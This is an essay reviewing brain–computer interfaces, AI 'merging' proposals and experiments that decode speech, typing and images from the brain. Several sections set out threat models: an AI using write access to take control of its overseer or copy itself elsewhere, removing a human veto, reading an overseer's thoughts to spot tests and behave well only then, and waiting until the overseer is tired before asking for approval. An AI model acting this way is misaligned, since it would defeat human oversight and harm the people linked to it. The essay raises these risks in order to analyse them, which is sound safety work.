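A device that lets an AI put content into a person's brain gives the AI a new way to interfere with that person. niplav points out that people have always faced others who try to manipulate them by talking, and have arguably evolved some defences. There was no evolutionary pressure to develop defences against direct interference with neurons. Designers could restrict the AI to a few brain regions and a few bits of information, but this would make the link less useful, and niplav doubts that it would contain the effects, because the brain is not made of separate modules. In the worst case, an AI confined to one computer could take control of the connected person and use them to start copies of itself elsewhere.

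The simplest reply is to build a device that only reads thoughts. niplav agrees that this removes the danger of direct takeover, although the AI would still learn about human psychology faster. If the person also wore earphones, the AI might still have considerable influence, because it could read their response to each sentence and adjust the next one, much as a good salesperson does by watching a customer's face.

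A second reply is that controlling someone through their neurons may be very hard. Dennett's story of Tom and the imaginary brother suggests that a single inserted belief would soon conflict with everything else the person knows. But an AI might not need to insert beliefs. A change of mood or a slight reluctance to investigate further wouldn't conflict with anything the person knows. Stimulation experiments can show how much of this kind of control is possible.

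niplav also argues that an unaligned AI has something to gain from removing the human. This assumes an AI that pursues its goal as fully as it can. If the connected person can veto its plans or change its goal, the person is an obstacle, whatever the goal happens to be. An AI told to maximise a factory's output would produce more if the manager could not stop it from running the machines past their safety limits. The AI would not need to harm the manager. With write access, the easiest way to get rid of a veto might be to make the manager stop wanting to use it.

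An AI would have the same incentive with any overseer who has an off switch, so this isn't an argument against BCIs alone. But a BCI changes how easily the AI could act on that incentive. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser of this kind, and adds that nobody has worked out how to specify the second sort. The conclusion is sound for extreme maximisers, but connecting people to weaker or less single-minded systems might still have some benefit.

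Carl Shulman, a researcher whose remark also appears in the comments on niplav's post, thinks the plan is close to circular, because creating an aligned AI by linking it to people basically requires an aligned AI to link them to. Anyone who already had one would not need the link to make it safe, and the AI could develop the interface later if people still wanted it. This is a strong objection to merging, but it is weaker if alignment comes in degrees. An AI could then be reliable enough to work with but not reliable enough to leave unsupervised, and better oversight would be useful in that case.

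Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, sees a use for reading brains without any merging. He suggests that American and Chinese leaders might be able to use it to verify that they were telling each other the truth about a treaty on artificial general intelligence. He is more doubtful about making adults much more intelligent, because many differences in ability between people arise during early brain development. But he says enhancement could help with alignment if it reached a large scale before artificial general intelligence existed.

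### Bandwidth and control

Some of the scepticism comes from inside the industry. Robinson (2025), in *The brain implant revolution is here*, interviewed Tom Oxley, a neurologist and co-founder of the brain-implant company Synchron. In the version of the interview in News Corp Australia's *Beyond ’26*, Oxley disagrees with Musk about whether BCIs can make AI safe: "The problem isn't bandwidth, it's behavioural control." He argues that AI is improving exponentially, while biology limits human thinking however much people enhance it. He expects that people will never fully understand every output or decision of an AI model, and wants safety to come from governance and oversight.

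A supervisor can gain more control over an AI without a higher-bandwidth connection to it. Suppose an AI takes 50 actions a second, and a supervisor needs two seconds to notice a mistake and press stop. By then the AI has taken 100 more actions. If a brain implant cuts the delay to half a second, the AI still takes 25. A rule that makes the AI wait for approval before any risky action reduces the number of unapproved risky actions to zero, and the supervisor can give that approval with a mouse.

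Such a rule keeps the AI waiting much of the time, though, and approval is of little use if the supervisor doesn't understand the request. Control depends partly on information, so Oxley's contrast is too sharp. But if he is right that full understanding is out of reach, people will need limits on what an AI may do that hold even when nobody has followed its reasoning, and a faster link does not provide such limits.

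Oxley also told Robinson that algorithms already manipulate people, and that connecting algorithms to the brain risks letting AI shape thoughts and desires at a level people may not notice. Synchron competes with Neuralink, so he has a commercial interest in disputing Musk's case, but his warning applies to his own products too. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* reports that he still sees interfaces covering the whole brain as the future, with the treatment of psychiatric and neurological disorders driving their development.

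### Suggestions that feel like one's own ideas

Urban worried about hackers who change people's thoughts without their knowledge. The tertiary layer he describes creates a similar problem even without a hacker. For example, a government minister's AI might suggest postponing an inspection of the company that runs the AI. If the suggestion appears on a screen, the minister can ask who benefits, but if it feels like her own sudden idea, she has no reason to ask, because she knows that she doesn't work for the company.

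People do check their own ideas. A mathematician with a hunch still writes out the proof, which succeeds or fails no matter where the hunch came from. Such checks would still work with the tertiary layer. But the minister would lose the checks that depend on knowing the source, such as asking whether an adviser has an interest in the matter or has been wrong about it before. For a judgment that nobody can prove, such as whether an inspection can wait, those may be the only checks she has time for.

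Second opinions would also be less reliable. If the minister and a colleague she consults are linked to the same AI, they may agree because it gave them both the same suggestion, yet she will take their agreement as evidence that the idea is right. Musk's hope that many AI-extended people would keep one another in check therefore depends on their using AI systems that don't make the same mistakes.

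Every suggestion from the AI could carry a label, perhaps a distinct sensation, so that the user always knows where it came from. A stored record of what the AI sent would also let a monitor trace the idea afterwards. Either measure might work, but a label would conflict with Musk's central aim, which is for the AI to stop feeling like something separate. The minister needs to feel that separation to know when to be suspicious. The stimulation experiments bear on whether people can tell an outside influence on their brain from their own doing.

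### What an overseer could no longer keep private

Overseers also rely on knowing things that the AI doesn't, such as which runs are tests, which samples of its work they will check, or what would make them shut it down. If the AI can read from the overseer's brain that a run is a test, it can behave well just for that run, so its good behaviour there is no longer evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

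Musk has said that thoughts would leave the head only by choice, which would solve this problem if the filter were perfect. But if the device picked up unintended activity, a person keeping a secret might have to avoid thinking of it, rather than just avoid saying it as in conversation, and that is hard to do while running the test.

An AI company could reduce the problem by keeping the details of its tests from anyone with a link to the AI, just as in a double-blind medical trial neither the patients nor the doctors who treat them know who is getting the real drug. The linked person could not reveal those details, but they would also know less about what they were supposed to supervise, and people without implants would do an essential part of the oversight. Alternatively, a device could send information to the person without reading anything from their brain. This would protect the secrets,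 but it would not speed up output from the brain, which Musk considers the main bottleneck.

A readable brain is useful when the person is under scrutiny, as in Shulman's example of leaders who want to prove that they are keeping a treaty. But it is a disadvantage when the person is supposed to scrutinise the AI, because the AI could recognise a test from the person's thoughts. This would hardly matter with a fully aligned AI, which would behave the same way whether or not it recognised the test. It matters most when people are still trying to find out whether the AI is aligned.

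### A proposal to link people to each other

One commenter under niplav's post asks why nobody proposes connecting human brains to one another, given that people already share most of their values. The 2026 post *telepathy is algorithmically easy* contains a detailed proposal of this kind. Its author takes the hardware for granted, at roughly a million times the resolution of a 256-channel implant, and asks how two people could learn to exchange thoughts through it. The training would go in stages:

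1. Each person wears a virtual reality headset and a suit that produces touch sensations. A model learns which brain activity goes with which sights, sounds and touches, and learns to reproduce that activity.
2. The model learns to predict what the person will write or say, at first one second ahead and eventually ten or more. The author expects this to take a few months, and thinks that the scheme is most likely to fail here.
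3. A shared translator connects the two people, with a weak signal at first to limit strange effects.
4. The pair talk aloud while sending thoughts, and correct the errors in words. One of them might send the structure of paraxanthine, for example, and the other might take it for the closely related caffeine.
5. After about four months they communicate better through the link than by unaided speech, and later they correct most errors without speaking.

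Each person would control what they send and receive, and every incoming thought would carry a label identifying its sender, which is the kind of label the minister needs. The translator would also learn to leave out raw sensations and movement signals, because the author believes these do most to make people feel they have lost control of themselves.

The author personally estimates that the scheme has about a 55% chance of working at least this well if suitable hardware exists, and about a 45% chance of failing entirely. In the most extreme 10% of cases, the author expects that the two people would be more like one mind than two after a year. The author also estimates around a 30% chance that an implanted group of ten could carry out a "pivotal act", a single achievement that averts a catastrophe.

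The author is about 75% confident that the precautions would prevent immediate hallucinations and psychosis and, if they do, about 80% confident that no slower, learned psychosis would follow. Together, these estimates imply about a 60% chance of avoiding both problems and a 40% chance of at least one.

The second stage, on which the rest of the scheme depends, drew the most damaging objection and has very little evidence behind it. A commenter asked whether anyone had shown that a model can predict speech seconds in advance. The author cited the study with the ten short phrases, in which accuracy was 45% for such predictions and 68% at the moment of speech. When the commenter objected that this was far from reading any sentence a person might improvise, the author conceded that they had confused two decoders in the study and promised to amend the post. They still expected better hardware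 to close the gap, because the vocabulary of decoders that work sound by sound has grown from 50 words to 125,000 while their error rate has only roughly doubled. But those decoders read speech that people are attempting at the time, and the author accepts that predicting speech in advance will probably scale less well.

The fourth stage works because both people want to find the errors and have roughly the same understanding of the world. This might not hold if an AI replaced one of them. When the receiver says "caffeine", the sender corrects them, but an AI sender that preferred the mistaken version could agree with it. The person could not independently check this through the link, because the AI would be the only authority on what it had meant to send.

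The scheme would also become harder to monitor as it succeeded. While the person and the AI still talk aloud, an outsider can record their conversation and compare it with the signals. Once the corrections no longer need words, the outsider has no new conversation to record and must rely on a copy of the translator that was accurate when the two last spoke.

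## Experiments that read speech, text and images from the brain

The telepathy scheme, like most proposals for merging, rests on the assumption that a device can read thoughts well. The most accurate decoders so far read only the commands that a paralysed person's brain issues for moving the lips, tongue and jaw.

### How a speech decoder works

Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, reported what they believe was the first decoder to handle a large vocabulary. Their participant, T12, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away control of the muscles. She could make sounds but not intelligible words. Two of her four electrode arrays were in area 6v, which helps control speech movements. The other two were in area 44, part of Broca's area, which earlier research had linked to speech production.

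The decoder works in three steps:

1. Each electrode picks up voltage spikes from nearby neurons. A computer counts the spikes in short time bins, which last 10 or 20 milliseconds in the group's later work, and also measures the strength of the signal.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the recent measurements into a probability for each of 39 phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and for the silence between words.
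3. A language model combines these probabilities with the statistics of English and selects the likeliest sentence, which can change as more sounds arrive.

Suppose T12 has just said "we walked the dog in the", and the network gives "bark" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and "park" a probability of 0.4. If the language model rates "park" as 50 times likelier than "bark" after those words, the combined odds are 0.4 × 50 to 0.5, or 40 to 1 for "park". "Park" is nearly always the right choice. But if she did mean "bark", the screen would still show "park", even though the network had rated "bark" higher based on her brain signals.

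Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. T12's rate was 23.8% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. She attempted to speak at 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record for any BCI, though ordinary conversation runs at about 160.

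The language model contributed a good part of that accuracy. The network's own phoneme error rate was 19.7%. If those errors were independent, the network would get every phoneme right in only 42% (0.803⁴) of four-phoneme words, yet about three quarters of the final words were right. When Willett and colleagues cut the vocabulary to 50 words, the phoneme error rate was no better, at 21.4%, but the word error rate dropped to 9.1% because the device had fewer words to choose from. Still, the network got about four in five phonemes right before the language model was applied, so the sentences were not mostly guesswork.

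T12 had to cooperate closely. On each test day she first tried to say 260 to 480 sentences shown on a screen, and by the last day the network's training data had grown to 10,850 sentences. Electrode position was just as important. One second of activity from area 6v was enough to tell 50 words apart with 94% accuracy. Accuracy from area 44 was below 12%, so an implant there alone would have revealed almost nothing about what she was trying to say.

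### More accurate implants

Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, reduced the error rate to about a tenth of T12's. Their participant, a man in his 40s with ALS, had 256 electrodes in the speech areas of the motor cortex and a neighbouring language area. After 30 minutes of training data, the decoder got 0.44% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, with another 1.4 hours of data, it got 9.8% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Further training reduced the error rate to 2.5%, at 31.6 words a minute. Card and colleagues put the error rate of smartphone dictation at about 5%.

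Those figures come from prompted sentences, but the man also spent more than 248 hours over eight months using the device for his own conversations. These had no script to check the output against, so the researchers asked him what he had meant or worked it out from the context. For the sentences they could check, the word error rate was 3.7%. This is strong evidence that a decoder can identify words a person has only just thought of, as long as the person is trying to say them. The system also rarely started decoding when he did not want to speak.

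Other systems are faster but less accurate. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review from August 2026, describes one that reached a median of 78 words a minute with a 25% word error rate. It also notes that current speech implants send no signals back into the brain. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) enabled two people to type by decoding their attempted finger movements. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences, and a language model improved the result.

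All of these people were trying to be understood, so their results support premise 1 only for messages that a person sends deliberately. The worry about thought-level communication is mostly about words that people keep to themselves.

### Inner speech in the motor cortex

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) looked for those words in T12 and three other people. T15 and T17 had ALS, and T16 had had a stroke. T17 could move only his eyes. All four had electrodes implanted in the motor cortex as part of a trial of devices for restoring movement and communication.

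In the first task, the participants used seven short words in seven different ways. They tried to say the words aloud, mouthed them, listened to them and read them silently. They also imagined them as mouth movements, in their own voice and in someone else's voice. Chance accuracy was 14.3%. A simple decoder correctly identified 73% of the words T12 imagined speaking and 98% of those she tried to say aloud. For T16, it identified 92% of the words she heard and 80% of those she tried to say aloud.

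Each word produced a similar pattern of activity in all these conditions, though the pattern was weaker when the person did not attempt to speak. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore also decode inner speech at better than chance in the three people who took this test. Someone who trains an implant only to talk through it may also be training it to roughly decode their inner speech.

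Kunz and colleagues then built a real-time decoder for whole imagined sentences. Participants saw a sentence and said it silently at their own pace. With a 50-word vocabulary, word error rates were 24% for T12, 14% for T15 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, they ranged from 26% to 54% across three sessions with T15 and T16. The "74% accuracy" figure for the study comes from the 26% error rate, the best result with the larger vocabulary.

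The sentence decoder learned from up to an hour of inner speech, plus attempted speech from earlier sessions. A language model again turned phonemes into sentences, and for T15 a larger language model rescored the candidate sentences. The three large-vocabulary tests contained a total of only 69 sentences. The participants also wanted the decoder to work, and preferred inner speech because it took less physical effort and looked more natural.

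### What the implants picked up without being asked

In other tasks, nobody told the participants to use inner speech. T12 memorized three arrows (for example, up, right, up) and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers expected her to do this by silently repeating the words. For each of the three positions, simple decoders could distinguish sequences that differed only in that arrow at better than chance.

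The signal might have come from planning the hand movements, so the researchers ran two comparisons. They could not detect it in the same brain area when T12 remembered a single arrow, which is easy to do without words, or when she copied a line drawing from memory, which involved a sequence of movements. When they later asked her to remember the arrows as words, the signal was stronger than when they asked her to picture them. These results are good evidence that the electrodes were picking up unspoken words. The effect was weaker in T16.

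T15 and T16 also counted shapes of a particular colour in a crowded grid that always held between 10 and 20 of them. The researchers ran an inner-speech decoder on the recordings, using a language model that treated each number independently of its neighbours. The model contained only number words, so the decoder would output numbers whatever the brain was doing. The evidence that it detected counting is that the numbers tended to rise during the count, but not when the researchers ran the same analysis on other silent sentences.

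With the ordinary large-vocabulary language model, the decoder produced only about 0.45 numbers per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, even though each had counted at least ten shapes. An eavesdropper who already knew the person was counting would therefore learn much more than one who did not. An AI working on a task with someone will often have this kind of knowledge.

Finally, the participants responded to prompts such as "think about your favorite quote from a movie". The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the sentences were gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the text, partly for privacy and partly because they could not tell whether it matched what the person had been thinking. They could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from any participant's free thought.

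These results show that a speech implant in the motor cortex can pick up some of the words people use to remember and count. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* distinguished the motor cortex from other regions that hold private thoughts, but the results show that this separation is not complete. The study gives no reason to think that the same electrodes would pick up thoughts that never take the form of words.

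### Two safeguards

If attempted and inner speech look so similar, a device needs some way to tell them apart. Kunz and colleagues found one by mixing attempted and imagined words at random within the same session. They averaged the brain activity over all the attempted words to get a vector a, and over all the imagined words to get a vector s. The direction from one average to the other is

v = (a − s) / |a − s|

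and they called it the "motor-intent" dimension. For any recording x, they could remove this component by calculating x − (x·v)v. Decoders could then still identify the words about as well as before, but were worse at telling whether the person had attempted or only imagined them. Intent to speak therefore seems to have a signal of its own, largely separate from the choice of word. Even T17 had this signal, though he could not move his mouth at all.

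The first safeguard uses this difference. The researchers trained a decoder on attempted sentences labelled with their phonemes and on imagined sentences labelled as silence. In tests on recordings, it decoded attempted speech as well as a normal decoder did and produced almost nothing from inner speech. They have not yet verified it in live use.

The second safeguard is for people who want to communicate by inner speech. The decoder stays locked until the person silently says a keyword, "chittychittybangbang", which is unlikely to come up by accident. T12 tested this live with 40 sentences, each once with the keyword and once without. The device worked correctly in 79 of 80 cases (98.75%).

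Eighty trials are too few to measure rare failures. A decoder that unlocked by mistake once in every 200 silent sentences would have an 82% chance of making no errors in 40 keyword-free trials. Yet for someone who silently said 1,000 sentences a day, it would unlock by mistake about five times a day. The keyword also controls only when the decoder is on, so the decoder may send a stray thought that comes just after the keyword along with the intended message.

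Both safeguards are software that controls what the device outputs, but the electrodes still record the activity behind the inner speech. Anyone with access to the recordings could train another decoder without a safeguard, as the researchers did for comparison. Musk's assurance that thoughts would leave the head only by choice therefore depends on whoever controls the decoder, and if an AI controls it, the person has no filter of their own.

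### Typing decoded from outside the skull

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes typing without surgery, mainly through MEG. It has two versions, which researchers tested on different people and under different conditions.

*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 1. Thirty-five healthy volunteers memorised short Spanish sentences and typed them without seeing the text. The decoder received half a second of brain recording for each key press, so it was given the timing of each key press but not which key was pressed. On average, it got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that the work has since appeared in Nature Neuroscience, with average errors of 29% for MEG and 65% for EEG.

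Version 1 mostly reads finger movements. Its wrong letters tended to be close to the right ones on the keyboard, and a simple analysis of its internal states separated left-hand keys from right-hand keys. A language model based on sequences of up to nine characters then corrected the letters. One volunteer typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and the decoder produced the correct Spanish for "the benefit outweighs the risks". Since the volunteer had pressed the wrong keys, the model must have supplied at least some of the right letters from context.

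*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, June 2026) presented version 2, which does not need to know when each key was pressed. Nine volunteers each spent ten hours in the MEG scanner and typed 22,000 sentences in total. The average word error rate was 39%, and the best participant's was 22%. The recordings still come mainly from the motor cortex during real typing, so the volunteers were cooperating both physically and mentally.

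The final stage is a version of the language model Qwen3-4B that the team trained further for this task, according to *Text Without Typing*. The Decoder's figures show what this stage adds:

| Processing of version 2's data | Wrong characters | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 28% | 55% |
| Character-sequence model, as in version 1 | 26% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 31% | 39% |

The large language model gets more words right but more characters wrong. When the brain signal is weak, it tends to produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the original. For the participant with the worst results, "cars are not allowed on this road" came out as "had she not fallen down the stairs". A reader who saw only the decoded sentence would have no reason to doubt it, whereas garbled letters would show that something had gone wrong.

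Version 2's slightly worse figure of 31% is not comparable with version 1's 29%, because version 2 had more varied sentences, different volunteers and no information about when each key press happened.

Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes version 2 as capable of real-time decoding, but The Decoder reports that it does not yet decode in real time. Meta also compares its 61% word accuracy with 8% for other non-invasive methods, though people in those experiments may have been doing something quite different from typing. Accuracy keeps improving as training data grows, and Zhang and colleagues expect more data to close part of the gap with implants. The gap is still large, as The Decoder puts the word error rate of implants for typing below 2%.

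### Accuracy that does not come from the brain

A decoder can score well without reading much from the brain even if it doesn't rely on a language model. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025), Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues described a method for identifying the words that people hear or read. They used EEG and MEG recordings from 723 people. The decoder's top ten choices from 250 words included the right one in up to 37% of cases, compared with 4% by chance.

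Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found a flaw in this method. For each word, the decoder receives three seconds of brain recording from the start of the word, and it processes all the words in a sentence together. If one word starts at 0 seconds and the next at 0.15 seconds, the second recording is mostly a copy of the first, shifted by 0.15 seconds. A neural network can detect the shift and work out that the first word was very short, and therefore more likely to be "the" than "yesterday".

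To find out how much this mattered, the researchers replaced the brain recordings with an artificial signal unrelated to speech. They tested the decoder on the 50 most frequent words, where guessing would give about 2% accuracy.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brain recordings, all words together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, all words together | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
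| Brain recordings, each word separately | 9.5% |

Nearly all the benefit of processing the words together came from timing. The main test used about 80 hours of recordings from one volunteer, and the effect also appeared in 32 other volunteers. The tests used words that people perceived rather than typed. Jayalath and Parker Jones add that this kind of leak is not an issue when the decoder isn't given the time each word begins. Version 2 of Brain2Qwerty should therefore avoid the problem, since it receives no key-press times.

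When the researchers decoded each word separately, averaged five recordings of the same word and added a language model, the word error rate fell to 36.6%. This is impressive for a method without surgery, but the test used a vocabulary of only 92 words, and they gave the decoder the number of words in each sentence and each word's start time. A decoder reading private thoughts wouldn't have this information, and people rarely think the same sentence five times.

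Uncued speech is harder to decode. In *Neural Decoding of Spontaneous Overt and Intended Speech* (Dash, Ferrari and Wang, 2024), seven healthy people said "yes" or "no" whenever they liked. From MEG recordings, a decoder identified the spoken word 90% of the time but the intended word only 67% of the time. If the errors are balanced, 67% accuracy provides less than 0.1 bits of information per answer.

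### Reading areas beyond the motor cortex

A device in the motor cortex mostly reads what the body is about to do, while other areas carry more of the reasoning behind it. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) describes work by Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology on the posterior parietal cortex, which is involved in reasoning, attention and planning. While an implant user played blackjack, some neurons responded to the value of each card and others to the running total of the hand. Some became active when the player decided whether to take another card.

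An opponent who could read those neurons would know the player's hand and decision. But reading single neurons that respond to card values is still far from transcribing the player's reasoning. Andersen's group has also decoded internal dialogue from the parietal cortex of two people, though only with an extremely limited vocabulary.

fMRI reads much more of the brain at once. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that, according to Physics World, can follow continuous language for extended periods. Three volunteers each spent 16 hours in the scanner listening to stories. From these scans, the researchers built a model that predicts a person's brain response to any piece of text. To decode a new scan, a language model proposes ways for the text to continue, and the program keeps those whose predicted responses fit the scan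 best.

The output usually follows the gist rather than the wording. For example, when a speaker said that she did not have her driver's license yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not even started learning to drive. Measured by word error rate, that is almost a complete failure. The language model makes the output fluent, but information about the topic has to come from the scan.

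NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* reports that the decoder also produced rough descriptions of silent films. When participants imagined telling one of five stories, researchers could tell from the output which one it was. A correct choice among five carries at most 2.3 bits of information, so this falls well short of reading an unknown story from someone's imagination. NIH also reports that scans of the prefrontal region alone, or of a large region towards the back of the brain, were enough to recover most of the same word sequences, so a person couldn't keep the story private by shielding one part of the brain.

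In *Mind captioning* (2025), Tomoyasu Horikawa used brain activity to generate written descriptions of wordless video. He scanned six volunteers while they watched more than 2,000 short clips, then fitted a linear mapping from their brain activity to a language model's vectors for written captions of the clips. To describe a new scan, a program repeatedly changed the words of a draft until the draft's vector matched the one predicted from the scan. The resulting description identified the right clip among 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1% by chance.

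When the volunteers only remembered a clip, the best results were close to 40%. Because the test compares the right clip with 99 wrong ones, fluent prose alone cannot produce a good score. The method also worked when Horikawa left out the brain's language areas.

This is close to the direct test that Millidge's argument lacked, and it supports his claim about linear mappings, at least for the events in a short video. It also partly answers Strasser's point about labels, because a decoder trained on watched clips also worked on remembered ones. But the volunteers were recalling real clips, not making up their own images.

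Decoded images need the same caution as decoded sentences. The team behind Brain2Qwerty had already generated images from brain activity in 2023, according to The Decoder. An image generator can fill in a convincing background, just as a language model can fill in a convincing clause, so a sharp image is weak evidence of how much detail came from the brain.

### Resistance and transfer between people

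Tang and colleagues also tested whether people could deliberately disrupt the fMRI decoder. Volunteers heard a story while silently counting by sevens, naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling another story made the decoding significantly worse. Decoders trained on other people's scans performed barely above chance. The researchers concluded that a person has to cooperate both when the decoder is trained and when it is used.

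The need for training has since become a weaker protection. In a 2025 study, *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth adapted a decoder trained on earlier volunteers to a new person, using about an hour of that person's scans instead of 16. The new person could listen to stories or watch silent films, so someone who could not follow spoken language could also supply the data. Volunteers still had to lie motionless and pay attention to the screen.

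A person who silently lists animals to resist a decoder has less attention left for anything else. An overseer who wanted to keep a linked AI from learning that a run was only a test would have to keep up the distraction while checking the AI's work. The decoder in these experiments also made no attempt to get around the distraction. An AI that could choose its questions might wait until the person stopped, or mention the secret and look for a reaction.

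Some mental states may be harder to suppress than words. Scientific American reports that EEG, which rarely produced a readable sentence in the typing experiments, can track alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety. Without decoding any words, an AI could detect when its overseer was tired and choose that moment to request approval.

### Decoding ahead of awareness

People also need time to hold back a thought, and some decoders may act before they can. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down after a car crash in 2008, had implants in both the motor cortex and the posterior parietal cortex. When she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, the device played tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The piano seemed to her to play itself, and she described the keys going down "without me thinking about it".

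Andersen, who led the trial, told Scientific American that the system detected Smith's intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted it. His explanation is plausible, but it is hard to measure when someone becomes aware of an intention, because the measurement depends on the person's own report. Smith's experience could also have other causes. She was playing a familiar tune, and people often play tunes they know well without thinking about each note. The device also didn't require her to move a finger, so the notes may have come sooner than she expected.

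Other evidence makes an early signal plausible, though none of it tests awareness. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* (2023) reports a slow brain wave before a silently spoken sound, much like the one before a movement. Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech* describes a companion study to Brain2Qwerty's first version. In that study, the context and meaning of a sentence appeared in MEG recordings before its words, syllables and letters. A decoder that read the meaning would therefore have an earlier signal than one that waited for finger movements.

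Synchron says it has found something similar in unpublished work. Its device can detect an error signal just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen, slightly before the user notices the mistake. Oxley points out that automatic correction would make the device faster but would mean acting on the user's behalf. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California, is sceptical of broader claims that such systems could respond to subconscious wants, because what they can decode depends on hard-to-collect training data.

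Smith had chosen to play the tune, so the device did not reveal a wish she was trying to hide, but she did lose the chance to change her mind about the next note. A designer could restore that chance by holding each command for half a second so that the user could cancel it. The delay would ruin a piano performance but would hardly matter for an email. It would not help with a linked AI that reads the signals directly, because the AI would detect the person's intention before they could decide whether to share it.

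### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is true for words a person tries to say and partly true for words a cooperative person silently recites. Implants have so far recovered fragments of unprompted inner speech. Scanners can recover the gist of stories people hear and scenes they watch or remember. No experiment described here has produced an accurate transcript of someone's spontaneous private thoughts.

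Some of these limits come from the equipment. Willett and colleagues found that doubling the electrodes multiplied T12's word error rate by about 0.57. If the same held for inner speech, which nobody has shown, quadrupling the electrodes would cut a 54% error rate to about 18%. More electrodes would not solve the labelling problem that Strasser raised. But an AI that talks to a person all day could collect many labels, for instance by matching brain activity with what the person says a moment later.

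People can therefore keep much of their thinking from today's devices, but mostly because free thought is hard to decode, not because they control what the electrodes record. T12 was using words to memorise the arrows, as people do with phone numbers, and those words showed up in the recording though she hadn't chosen to share them.

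## Measurements of how much a person can take in and check

Under premise 3, the exchange would be too fast, or too foreign in form, for the person to understand or filter. Researchers have measured the speed of human perception and action since the 1950s, but they have fewer measurements of people's ability to check what they take in, which an overseer needs most.

### Ten bits a second

In 1952 the psychologist Hick asked people to respond to one of several signals and varied the number of options. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, their reaction time rose linearly with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling of the options, which adds one bit, added about the same amount of time. Such experiments give rates of about 5 bits per second. At that rate, choosing among eight options takes about 0.4 seconds longer than choosing between two.

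Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, compared such experiments with typing, video games and memory contests, and concluded that people act on about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter for the task.

An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. English text carries only about 1 bit per character, because a reader can often guess the next letter from the ones before it. The typist's rate is therefore

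2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

Finger movement might limit the rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate seeing from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In a recent world record of 12.78 seconds, the player spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection, which gives 11.8 bits per second (65/5.5). The moves took only a little longer than the inspection, but they would take up nearly all the time if muscles were the main limit.

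The player also has to remember the cube, which might slow the inspection, but the 2018 record holder for memorising a shuffled deck of cards took in information at a slightly higher rate than the player does. The record holder memorised about 226 bits in 12.74 seconds and recalled them after a five-minute wait, much longer than the player has to remember the cube.

| Activity | Bits per second |
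|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Professional StarCraft | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These figures, all from Zheng and Meister, differ by up to a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is only approximate. Reading and recognising objects, which matter most to an overseer, are near the top of the range.

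The figure for speech comes from a 2019 comparison of languages by Coupé and colleagues. Speakers of some languages produce more syllables per second than others, but each of their syllables carries less information. *Professional or Amateur?* gives an average of around six syllables a second and an information rate of 35 to 40 bits a second, or roughly 6.5 bits per syllable.

The table's figure for listening to English, 13 bits per second, is lower than Coupé and colleagues' estimate mainly because the two assume different amounts of context. Coupé and colleagues measured how hard a syllable is to predict from the one before it. The table's figure is based on 1 bit per character, which assumes a reader who knows the whole preceding passage and so can predict much more.

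The senses take in information far faster than any of these rates. Each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second to the brain. Zheng and Meister conclude that people act on roughly one bit in every hundred million that their senses gather. They call that ratio perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

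This comparison weakens Musk's case for a faster link. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate a telephone could handle. They call the belief that one's inner life is much richer than anything one could express in real time "the Musk illusion". A person could take any of about 1,000 actions in the next second, which makes it feel as if they could take them all at once.

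### Objections to the figure

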